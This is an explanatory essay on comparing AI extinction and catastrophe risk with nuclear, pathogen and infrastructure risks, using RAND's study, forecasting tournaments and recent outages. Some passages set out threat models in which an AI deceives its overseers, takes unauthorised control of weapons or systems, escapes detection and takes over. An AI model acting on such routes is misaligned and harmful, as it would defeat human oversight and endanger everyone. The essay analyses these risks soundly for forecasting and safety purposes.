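The likelier route to catastrophe also depends on the AI's preferences. An AI that could plan might avoid a nuclear war if it expected to lose the power stations and data centres it runs on. Existing weapons would then be easier to use but no more likely to cause the catastrophe than new inventions.

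### When is it fair to count unproven parts?

Counting works well when two plans are alike in everything else. If one rocket needs a new engine, and another needs the same new engine plus a new fuel tank and a new guidance system, the second is less likely to fly. The conjunction rule applies here because the second rocket needs everything the first one does. If the rockets need different new parts, the count is still a reasonable guide as long as the parts are about equally difficult and don't depend on one another. If each new part has an 80% chance of working, a rocket that needs one has an 80% chance of success, and a rocket that needs three has a 51% chance.

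When existing weapons are guarded, their proven reliability is a poor guide to whether an AI would use them. A thief may do better with a new kind of fraud than by robbing a bank vault, because nobody is watching for the fraud. Nuclear weapons work reliably for the governments that own them, but that is little evidence that an intruder could get access to them.

The number of unproven parts is also a poor guide to whether a device will work when one ability would supply them all. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI is a brilliant inventor. If it is, it has a 95% chance of producing each part, and if it isn't, it has a 5% chance. A device with one unproven part then has a 23% chance of working. A device with three still has a 17% chance, because most of the doubt is about whether the AI is a brilliant inventor.

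### RAND's study of three routes

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined specific ways AI might cause human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He, an engineer and a mathematician set out to test the falsifiable hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill every human being, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction.

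They chose three dangers that people already regard as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. For the last, the study looked at malicious geoengineering, meaning deliberate heating of the planet, because the team thought that ordinary climate change would leave some habitable places even if AI sped it up. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's verdicts:

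| Threat | Main obstacle to extinction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | People are too numerous and too dispersed for the world's 12,000 or so warheads to kill them all, even with fallout and a nuclear winter | "No plausible way" for AI to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them | Not clear whether this is a likely extinction risk, but RAND "cannot rule out the possibility" |
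| Geoengineering | The AI would have to organise chemical production on a huge scale and hide it | "A true extinction threat", but it is unclear how AI would help to cause it |

Human extinction would be very hard to cause. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

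RAND's ranking of extinction threats is close to the reverse of the blog essay's, with nuclear weapons, which already exist in their thousands, in last place. RAND based that placing mostly on what a nuclear war would do, rather than on how hard it would be for an AI to start one. It considered three ways that AI might lead to nuclear use: a government gives it a part in launch decisions, it deceives the people who decide, or it takes control without permission. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) notes that the report treats deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, and sets them aside only because a single nuclear winter probably wouldn't kill everyone. A forecaster who counts the permanent collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe could accept all of RAND's findings and still rank nuclear weapons first. Axios'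 *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) observes that some people who talk of "doom" mean extinction, while others include lesser disasters.

### Four necessary conditions

RAND's team concluded that an AI would fail to exterminate humanity unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing
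- the ability to keep going without humans to maintain it

The conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient, so multiplying their probabilities gives an upper limit on the chance of extinction by these routes. If each condition had a 30% chance given the ones before it, the limit would be 0.8%. Carlsmith's premises gave a lower limit because they were sufficient but not all necessary.

The limit fails if one of the conditions isn't necessary, and the objective is the easiest condition to question. The report calls extinction implausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", but that actor could be a person. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats harmful human use as a separate pathway, which may begin with an AI system that works as intended. It also argues that an AI needs no hostility to be dangerous. Vermeer claims that none of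 the scenarios he studied could happen by accident, which is easier to defend than a claim about every possible scenario.

The need to manage without humans is a problem for the existing-weapons argument. According to the report, once enough people had died in a pandemic, the infrastructure that AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down. A sufficiently destructive nuclear war would presumably have the same effect. An AI that meant to hunt down the survivors would need robots that could run power stations and repair computers, and such robots don't exist. A plan to exterminate humanity with existing weapons would therefore still depend on at least one major invention.

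Assessing the threats one at a time may make extinction look harder than it is. RAND acknowledges that a capable enemy might combine methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. If two disasters each spared one person in a thousand, and the survivors of one were no more likely than anyone else to survive the other, about 8,000 people would be left. The actual number would be higher, because people in remote places would have a better chance of surviving both.

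Vermeer thinks it is "not absurd" to believe AI could one day kill everyone. He would not stop AI development for that reason, because people care a great deal about its likely benefits. An analysis of pathogens and warheads cannot settle how to weigh those benefits against a small risk of extinction. Vermeer recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and researching AI safety.

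### Must a takeover kill everyone?

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, makes two objections to the study. It sees no reason why a very advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods that RAND's staff thought of. It also argues that an AI would only need to take control, since it could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. The Netherlands then surrendered. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a German army was already fighting its way across the country, and an AI would need some equivalent of that army. People may also resist longer if they expect the enemy to kill them anyway. Still, conquerors have rarely needed to kill most of a population, and RAND's calculations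 about survivors don't show how hard it would be to make them obey.

One reader of the Observatory's reply asked for a concrete example of a method that RAND had missed. The reply contains only general suggestions, such as manipulating the media or hiring people with stolen money. Whether that is a failing depends on whether someone can have good reason to expect defeat without being able to describe it.

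### Losing without knowing the winning move

In Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that one can predict a result without predicting the moves that lead to it. He can't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. If he tried, he would guess the best move he could find, and he would guess the same move for an ordinary grandmaster in the same position. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only his forecast that the game will end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won.

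An outcome can be likely even when each specific way it could happen is unlikely. Suppose a beginner playing a strong chess program has a 99% chance of losing, spread evenly over 10,000 different ways to lose. Each way has a probability of about 0.01%. If he studied three of them and judged each very unlikely, he would be right, but he would still almost certainly lose. Similarly, low probabilities for nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering don't imply a low probability of catastrophe if there are many other routes.

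*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats the argument with the chess program Stockfish. The rules of chess fix every possible game, it explains, but nobody can picture all the consequences, and the stronger player is the one who knows more of them. Adler's review of the book describes its distinction between "hard calls" about the path events will take and "easy calls" about where they will end. No one can predict how each molecule in an ice cube will move, for example, but it is easy to predict that the cube will melt in a cup of water.

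A forecaster can therefore reject every named scenario and still expect a catastrophe without contradicting herself. But a search for particular routes does have value as evidence. Suppose she thinks a superhuman AI is equally likely to have many routes to victory or almost none. If there were many, a careful team of experts would find a convincing one 60% of the time, and if there were almost none, they would think they had found one 10% of the time. If the team finds nothing, her probability for "many" should fall from 50% to 31%. RAND's study would move her less, because RAND's team left two of its three routes open.

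### Is the opponent that much stronger?

Yudkowsky explains what such a forecast requires. When a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know, he can't predict a single turn, but he expects to arrive. For that he must know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. The equivalent claims about an AI concern its goals, its ability and its knowledge of the world. Each could be false, and ability alone isn't enough, since even a brilliant planner who had never seen the city might not get him there in time.

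Strong chess programs have long beaten people in games where both sides start with the same pieces. A hostile AI would start with no army or territory, in a world that people run. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the EA Forum, estimates how an unequal start would affect AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program. AlphaZero is rated about 3,500 and a grandmaster about 2,500. If each pawn is worth about 200 rating points, losing its queen should lower AlphaZero to about 1,500, and the grandmaster should win easily. The standard rating formula gives a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent an expected score of about 0.3%.

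That calculation probably overstates the handicap, because it assumes that a queen's value can be found by multiplying the value of a pawn in an even game. Versions of another program, Leela, that are trained for handicap games have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a queen. Even so, greater skill can make up for only some disadvantages, and how much it can make up for varies from game to game. In noughts and crosses, for example, a careful child can always force a draw, however intelligent the opponent.

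Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about AI. What a system can do depends on its tools, money, computers and human helpers as well as its intelligence, and an exceptional score on a cognitive test is not evidence of a complete path to extinction. They add that access can change, since operators may give a system a larger role over time. Companies might therefore give an AI much of what it lacked at first, whereas a chess program that starts without its queen is not given it back during the game.

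The existing-weapons argument and the stronger-opponent argument therefore apply best to different AI systems. An early AI only slightly more capable than its human opponents can't count on inventing anything, so which weapons already exist matters a great deal. Such an AI might also lose. The more capable an AI is relative to people, the safer it is to predict that it would win, and the less reason there is to think it would need existing weapons.

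The number of routes matters less if they all pass through the same bottleneck. Suppose an AI has 50 independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance of success, but can try none of them unless it first escapes detection. Once it has escaped, at least one route will almost certainly work. If its chance of escaping is 5%, the chance of catastrophe is just under 5%, and if its chance of escaping is 90%, the chance of catastrophe is about 90%. In the first case, each route has an overall chance of 0.5%, and a forecaster who treated these 50 chances as independent would estimate a 22% chance of catastrophe.

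Much of the disagreement is over whether such bottlenecks exist and would hold. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that a superintelligent AI would have to overcome many physical limits, and that researchers would have several natural checkpoints at which to reduce the danger. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book says that they don't settle, and perhaps can't settle, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

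The need for human maintainers is one of the stronger constraints for now, but it may weaken even if a hostile AI invents nothing. Another RAND paper warns that millions of ordinary robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving as the bodies of AI-enabled adversaries.

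## How should AI risk be compared with risk from existing infrastructure?

People who call AI more or less dangerous than nuclear weapons, or than an ageing power grid, often compare figures for different outcomes, and the ranking can reverse when the outcome changes. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, people with a record of accurate forecasts gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance, and AI a 2.13% chance, of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Hadshar reports that the same group put the chance of human extinction at 0.38% from AI and 0.074% from nuclear weapons. So they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause mass death, but about a fifth as likely to cause extinction.

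A comparison that avoids this problem takes five steps:

1. Fix one outcome, including its severity, region and period.
2. Estimate the probability of that outcome from all causes.
3. Divide the total by cause, with a rule for cases that have several causes and a residual category for causes that nobody has listed.
4. Estimate the total again for a world without the technology.
5. Check that the parts fit the whole.

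The total risk is estimated before it is divided among causes because people who start from a list of causes tend to assign too little probability to those not on it. Dividing the total shows how often AI would play a part in the outcome. Finding how much risk AI adds requires comparing the total with the risk in a world without AI.

### Counting a nuclear war once

Suppose a forecaster makes these estimates for the period to 2100, and that no two of the catastrophes ever happen together:

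| Catastrophe | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war in which AI plays no part | 5% | 6% |
| Nuclear war that AI helps to bring about | 2% | – |
| AI catastrophe without nuclear weapons | 3% | – |
| All other causes, listed or not | 2% | 2% |
| Total | 12% | 8% |

A report on AI would put the risk from AI at 5%, and a report on nuclear weapons would put the risk from those weapons at 7%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who adds them to the 2% for other causes will get 14%, which is too high because both figures include the risk of a nuclear war hastened by AI.

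The forecaster can avoid this by giving mixed cases their own row, as here, or by always assigning them to the weapon, or always to the AI system. Any of these rules keeps the total at 12%. But the risk from AI will look like 3% or 5% depending on the rule, so two people who use different rules will seem to disagree even when their underlying estimates are the same.

The added risk of AI is 4 percentage points, not 5, because half of the wars that AI hastens would have happened anyway. Abolishing nuclear weapons would remove 7 points of risk, if a hostile AI found no substitute for them. Abolishing both AI and nuclear weapons would remove 10 points rather than the sum of 11, because abolishing either one would prevent some of the same wars.

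### Gartner's forecast

The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) predicted in February that "by 2028" misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country. Its example is a power network whose AI model misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off whole regions. Applying the procedure shows that this forecast needs much more detail before anyone could compare it with another risk or check whether it was right.

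The predicted outcome is vague because Gartner doesn't define a shutdown by its length or by the number of people affected. "National critical infrastructure" could mean a country's whole grid, or one of the hundreds of power stations and waterworks that a government classes as critical. Failures at single facilities are common. The deadline is also unclear, because "by 2028" could mean by the start or the end of that year.

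The announcement uses the word "will" and gives no probability. It also doesn't specify who would determine the cause of a failure. This matters because Gartner's analyst Wam Voster says the next great failure may come from "a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal", and faulty updates were shutting down networks long before those networks used AI. In July 2022, a configuration error during an upgrade took down the network of the Canadian telecoms company Rogers across the country for most of a day, blocking many emergency calls and card payments.

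A version that someone could score would give a probability for a statement such as "Before 1 January 2029, a power cut leaves about half or more of the people in a G20 country without electricity, and the official investigation finds that the power cut would not have happened without an error in setting up an AI system."

### The record of national outages

Past events give a rough rate for such blackouts from all causes. Italy in 2003, Turkey in 2015 and Argentina in 2019 lost power almost everywhere, and India lost it for about half its people in 2012. That is at least four in the 24 years from 2003 to 2026, or one every six years. At that rate, the chance of at least one between Gartner's announcement and the end of 2028 is about 38%. If the forecast period ends with 2027 instead, the chance is about 27%.

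These figures cover every cause, so a blackout due to misconfigured AI must be less likely unless AI is raising the total. If Gartner meant whole-country blackouts, and "will" means a probability of at least 90%, AI alone would have to cause them almost five times as often as all causes combined have since 2003. Gartner probably meant something smaller. If misconfigured AI played a necessary part in one whole-country blackout in 20, the chance of one by the end of 2028 would be about 2.4%.

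Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, in the largest recent blackout in Europe. The blackout doesn't count towards this record because neither country is a member of the G20, but it does show what an official investigation can establish. Almost 11 months later, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission system operators, published the findings of a 49-member panel. Experts from two unaffected operators led the panel, whose members came from grid operators, regulators and coordination centres.

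Excessive voltage caused the Iberian blackout. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), generators in the south-west of Spain began to disconnect at 12:32:57. Many of them had been holding the voltage down, so each loss pushed it higher and made more disconnect. Within 24 seconds, the peninsula had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Automatic defences cut off customers to save the grid, but they could not stop this type of blackout.

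The panel found no single root cause. Spain allowed voltages close to the level at which generators disconnect. Wind and solar plants did not adjust to changes in voltage, and some conventional plants gave less support than the rules required. Operators also had to connect shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, by hand. At 12:32 about 42% of the reactor capacity was still unconnected, and there was no time to connect it.

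If an AI system had been controlling the voltage and had reacted badly, its error would have been one of several factors, most of them necessary for the blackout. Under the scorable version of Gartner's forecast, the blackout would count if the panel found that the grid would have survived without that error. A rule based on the main cause would give no clear answer. Automation could also lower the total risk, since a fast controller, with or without AI, might have connected the remaining reactors in time.

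Europe's official scale for grid incidents already gives forecasters a usable definition of the outcome. TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* describes that incident as a "scale 3 blackout", and the law requires a panel to investigate incidents of scale 2 or 3. The panel does not assign liability, but forecasters need only the causes. A forecast of "a scale 3 incident in which the panel's report lists an AI error as a factor" would specify both how severe the incident must be and who decides what caused it, though only for Europe.

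The blackout was also the first of its kind, so it would have fallen under "all other causes" in a list of causes based on earlier European blackouts. ENTSO-E has since blamed excessive voltage for a blackout in North Macedonia as well, Balkan Green Energy News reports.

### When AI is one cause among several

On Friday, November 13, 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the United States, for only the second time since the attacks of September 2001. Microsoft's email had failed the day before, and JPMorgan Chase's banking systems failed the following Monday. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on television that he believed AI was behind the failures. He relied on an unnamed contact in the technology industry, and in the same interview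 he called the incidents unrelated. The FAA, Microsoft and Chase each gave a different cause, and none blamed AI.

The explanation for the grounding took weeks to settle. Sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). The FAA then described a flood of data that destabilised old equipment at 17 of its 22 control centres for long-distance traffic. On 1 December its head told Congress that the cause was a badly installed router combined with a flaw in a fibre optic line (MPR News, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026). The trouble had begun on 21 October, when a contractor's technician tried to install equipment in Arkansas (NPR, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026).

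The FAA had a new AI system, called SMART, but ruled it out as the cause on the day of the failure (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). Nothing in the later testimony contradicts that. So a misconfiguration, apparently not of AI, has already shut down critical infrastructure nationwide in a G20 country within Gartner's period.

The other failures that month are harder to classify. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, relays a report that bank executives and National Security Agency officials blamed hurried software updates. AI models had been finding security flaws so quickly that organisations were installing more fixes at once than their systems could handle. If that is right, no AI system malfunctioned, and whether these outages count depends on whether the rule includes everything that would not have happened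 without AI or only errors by AI systems.

The with-and-without comparison avoids the argument over labels, but it has to count both the outages the updates may have caused and the attacks they may have prevented, which would have caused worse outages. It is uncertain whether the report applies to every case. An FBI official traced the Chase failure to a software release from earlier the same day but did not say whether it was a security fix.

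Including air traffic would raise the base rate. The only other nationwide grounding since 2001 came in January 2023, after someone accidentally deleted files from a database of notices to pilots, according to CNN's *FAA says unintentionally deleted files are to blame for nationwide ground stop*. Counting both groundings, the record has at least six shutdowns in 24 years, which raises the chance of another in a period as long as Gartner's from 38% to 51%. Including telecoms failures such as the one at Rogers would raise it further.

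This history doesn't show how often AI will cause outages once it runs more of the equipment. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming essential to managing the American energy grid, transport and communications. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on a cyber risk that they still struggle with. A count of outages up to 1990 would have included no cyberattacks, so it would have been a poor guide to the next 30 years. AI also depends on electricity and telecoms, so a blackout could disable some of the AI systems that operators need to restore power.

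### What a clean record proves

For many of the worst outcomes, the record contains no cases at all. A clean record still limits the risk. If the risk is the same every year, and p is the yearly probability, the chance of n years without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. One can then find the yearly risk that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

No country has used nuclear weapons in war since August 1945. With n = 81, the formula gives an upper bound of 3.6% on the yearly risk. If the risk had been higher, the chance of a record this long would have been below one in 20. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, and chatbots have been widely used for four years without an AI catastrophe. With n = 4, the formula gives an upper bound of 53%.

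These numbers are limits, not estimates, and they depend only on the dates, not on anything else about either technology. AI's limit is about 15 times as high only because its record is a twentieth as long.

Even 81 years without nuclear war are weak evidence about the risk over a long period. That record alone is compatible with a yearly risk as high as 3.6%, which would make nuclear war about 94% likely by 2100. Lowering that limit to 0.05% a year would take about 6,000 years without nuclear war. Any estimate that low must rest on other evidence, such as how deterrence works and how many warheads a war would use.

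Counting countries separately lowers the limit on each country's risk, but not the limit on the risk that at least one of them has a blackout. The G20 has 19 member countries, plus the European and African Unions. If none of the 19 had an AI-caused national blackout in four years, that would be 76 country-years without one, which would limit the risk to 3.9% per country per year. But if each of the 19 had a 3.9% risk, the chance of at least one such blackout in a year would be 53%, the same limit that four years without a blackout give for the group as a whole.

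The assumption of a constant risk is also doubtful, especially for AI. The chatbots of 2022 could do far less than the systems of 2026, so their harmlessness is weak evidence about the safety of systems that plan and act for days. The nuclear record includes close calls such as the false alarm of 1983, which make it less reassuring than 81 uneventful years would be. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so any surviving population will find no such catastrophe in its past, whatever the risk was.

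### Does AI extinction belong to any class of events?

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that extinction from AI has no suitable reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether humans would lose control of it.

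They accept that a risk can sometimes be estimated without a class of past cases. No asteroid has ended a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones, because physics connects the size of an impact to its frequency and its effects. There is no comparable theory for AI. They say this leaves only guesses, and that a government owes people a better justification than a guess when it restricts their freedom.

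Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on skilled amateur forecasters, is more hopeful about forecasting unusual events. Narayanan and Kapoor quote his example of Greece leaving the euro. No country had ever done that, but it could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and there are past cases of each. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human extinction caused by AI is far more unusual than anything Tetlock had in mind.

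A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They had partly anticipated this objection by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, and by favouring policies that would help whether the risk is high or negligible. Neither position makes a low estimate of the risk any better founded than a high one.

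The objection also applies unevenly. It is weak against the total for national blackouts, which have happened repeatedly, but strong against a figure for AI extinction. Extinction through nuclear war falls in between, because it has never happened, but researchers can count warheads and calculate how much smoke burning cities would produce. Listing these numbers side by side to two decimal places hides that difference.

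Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues propose a way to estimate risk without a reference class in *Dark Speculation* (2025). They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. They use the term "Lucretius problem" for judging risk only from the first group. One team would write detailed scenarios, and insurance underwriters would then estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something like this for terrorism. Under a government programme, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

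The proposal would move some dangers out of the residual category, but underwriters would still have to guess the probabilities, and detailed stories tend to raise people's guesses. Carpenter and colleagues partly guard against that by keeping the people who write the scenarios independent of those who price them. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers were told to assume a bomb and estimate the damage, which is easier than estimating the probability of a bombing.

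### The 2022 tournament

The tournament that ranked AI and nuclear weapons is still one of the most careful attempts to put numbers on such risks. It ran from June to October 2022 and involved 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. Participants wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and revised their answers. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, so the results reflect what participants thought before its release.

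Estimates of extinction risk should be compared within the same group of forecasters. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear weapons and 1% for all causes, so they rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The AI experts' median for AI was 3%. Comparing that with the superforecasters' figure for nuclear weapons would give a ratio of about 40, which is misleading because it mixes the two groups.

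The superforecasters estimated the total separately, so one can check whether the parts fit it:

| Superforecasters' medians for 2100 | More than a tenth of humanity dies | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Causes that don't come from humans | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of these | 7.98% | 0.47% |
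| Total, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |

The listed causes make up 88% of the superforecasters' total risk of mass death, but less than half of their total risk of extinction. The superforecasters seem to have attributed the rest of the extinction risk to causes that were not on the list, the opposite of what students and mechanics did with the car that wouldn't start.

But medians don't have to add up, even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people each see a 1% risk of extinction, one from AI alone, one from nuclear war alone and one from a pathogen alone. The median for each cause is zero, and the median total is 1%. Also, the pathogen figures came from a survey after the tournament, without the same debate. To learn how much risk the forecasters left for unlisted causes, one would have to subtract each person's estimates for the listed causes from that person's total.

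A survey after the tournament asked how likely AI would be to cause extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered gave 1%, compared with the median of 0.225% they had given without that assumption. A single person who held both estimates could give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance, since the overall risk can't be lower than the chance of AGI multiplied by the risk given AGI. If she thought AGI by 2070 was 90% likely, she would have to raise her overall estimate to at least 0.9% or lower her 1% estimate.

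*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, was that transformative AI would arrive in 2032. An older Metaculus forecast, which Hadshar lists for comparison with the tournament, gave AI extinction by 2100 a probability of 1.9%. Combining the two without checking their definitions would be a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, agreed with a 96% Metaculus forecast that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, because the question was really about exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought it had little bearing on policy.

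Extra money isn't always best spent on the larger risk. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity. But when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share, perhaps because they thought work on AI risk was short of money.

### Pessimists, optimists and whole numbers

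Some people give high estimates for every danger. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, reproduces the tournament's medians for a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100:

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Natural pathogen | 3.62% | 8.14% | 2.2 |

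The experts' estimate for natural diseases was more than twice the superforecasters', even though both groups could consult a long record of such diseases. If the experts were worried only about new technology, the two estimates should have been close. The experts may have known something about natural diseases that the superforecasters didn't, but a general tendency towards high estimates would produce the same gap.

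Comparing risks within one group's estimates removes much of the effect of general pessimism or optimism. The experts thought an engineered pandemic 1.26 times as likely as a natural one, and the superforecasters thought it 1.10 times as likely. The two groups nearly agreed about how the dangers compare, though their estimates of each differed by a factor of more than two. If a person multiplies every risk by the same factor, that factor cancels in the ratio of any two of their estimates, but not in the ratio of a pessimist's AI estimate to an optimist's nuclear estimate.

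General pessimism of this size can't explain the whole disagreement about AI, because the experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters'. Individuals within each group also differed widely. For example, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

Asking for whole percentages causes a different distortion, because a person can't answer 0.074%. If she won't say zero, her lowest answer is 1%, and she will give it to nuclear extinction, AI extinction and an asteroid impact alike. She then rates the asteroid as likely as AI extinction, although she may believe it is a thousand times less likely. Taking ratios of her answers doesn't correct this, because rounding up changes small numbers proportionally far more than large ones. Asking for "1 in how many?" lets her express the difference, but it might also suggest that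 the organisers expect tiny answers.

No realistic track record would reveal that a forecaster habitually overestimates very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never answers below 1%. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The rule that needs fewer forecasts also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the high end of her range.

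The tournament could not score answers about 2100, so it rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers. The superforecasters who did best at this gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction from AI, about a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The best experts gave 0.24%, against 3% for all experts. That could mean that better forecasters see less danger. Hadshar's alternative explanation is that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another a lot, and so know one another's opinions.

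### The risk of an epidemic, with and without AI

Asking the same people about the same outcome under different conditions avoids most of these distortions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* did this in 2025 with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalists. The outcome was specific: an epidemic in 2028 that humans cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' medians were:

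| Assumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures by AI companies to stop users from getting around a model's restrictions, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. An expert who tends to give high figures would do so in every row, so the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% and the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% are more informative than any single number.

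The 0.3% is an average over everything the experts thought might happen, including AI reaching the stated ability, so it is not the risk without AI. An expert who thought this 10% likely would have to put the risk without it at about 0.17%, because 10% of 1.5% plus 90% of 0.17% is 0.3%. The ability would then add about 1.3 percentage points of risk, not the 1.2 found by subtracting 0.3% from 1.5%. An expert who thought it more than 20% likely could not consistently give both figures, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%.

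Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. An expert who learned this should have raised her estimate from 0.3% to about 1.5%, unless she changed her mind about what the test showed.

A later survey suggests that people didn't make that move. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts almost the same question after o3's result. The median was again 0.3%, although the question used a broader definition that included outbreaks causing $1 trillion of damage. Most of the respondents were not in the earlier group, and some may not have known about o3. But experts may also overreact when asked to imagine a new ability, so 1.5% may have been too high from the start.

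Parry and colleagues compared forecasters' predictions with the results of an experiment. The nonprofit Active Site randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and gave them eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. One group had the internet, and the other had the internet and AI models from mid-2025. The forecasters' median predictions were that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would finish the three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

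After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median for a large outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat experiment found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. So a fivefold increase in the success rate would only about double their original estimate. That is reasonable if most of the danger comes from laboratory accidents or from people who already have the skills, since neither depends on what novices can do.

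*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk of part of the same outcome, epidemics caused by a lone attacker. It puts the yearly risk at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI enabled another tenth of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. These figures are lower than the 0.3% and the 1.25% to 1.5% in the institute's study, as they should be, because that study covers all epidemics that humans cause. The comparison is only a loose check because the two studies assume different abilities, but a lone-attacker estimate of 3% would have failed it.

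### Testing AI forecasters for consistency

AI models now make forecasts too, and one can check their answers to these questions for consistency years before anyone knows the outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar tested share-price forecasts using the rule that the probabilities of separate bands must add up, and the same method works for risks. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance of a national blackout in a G20 country by the end of 2028, a 25% chance of one that involves no AI error and a 10% chance of one that involves an AI error. Every blackout is of one kind or the other, so the first answer can't exceed the sum of the other two, which is 35%, and at least one of the three answers must be wrong.

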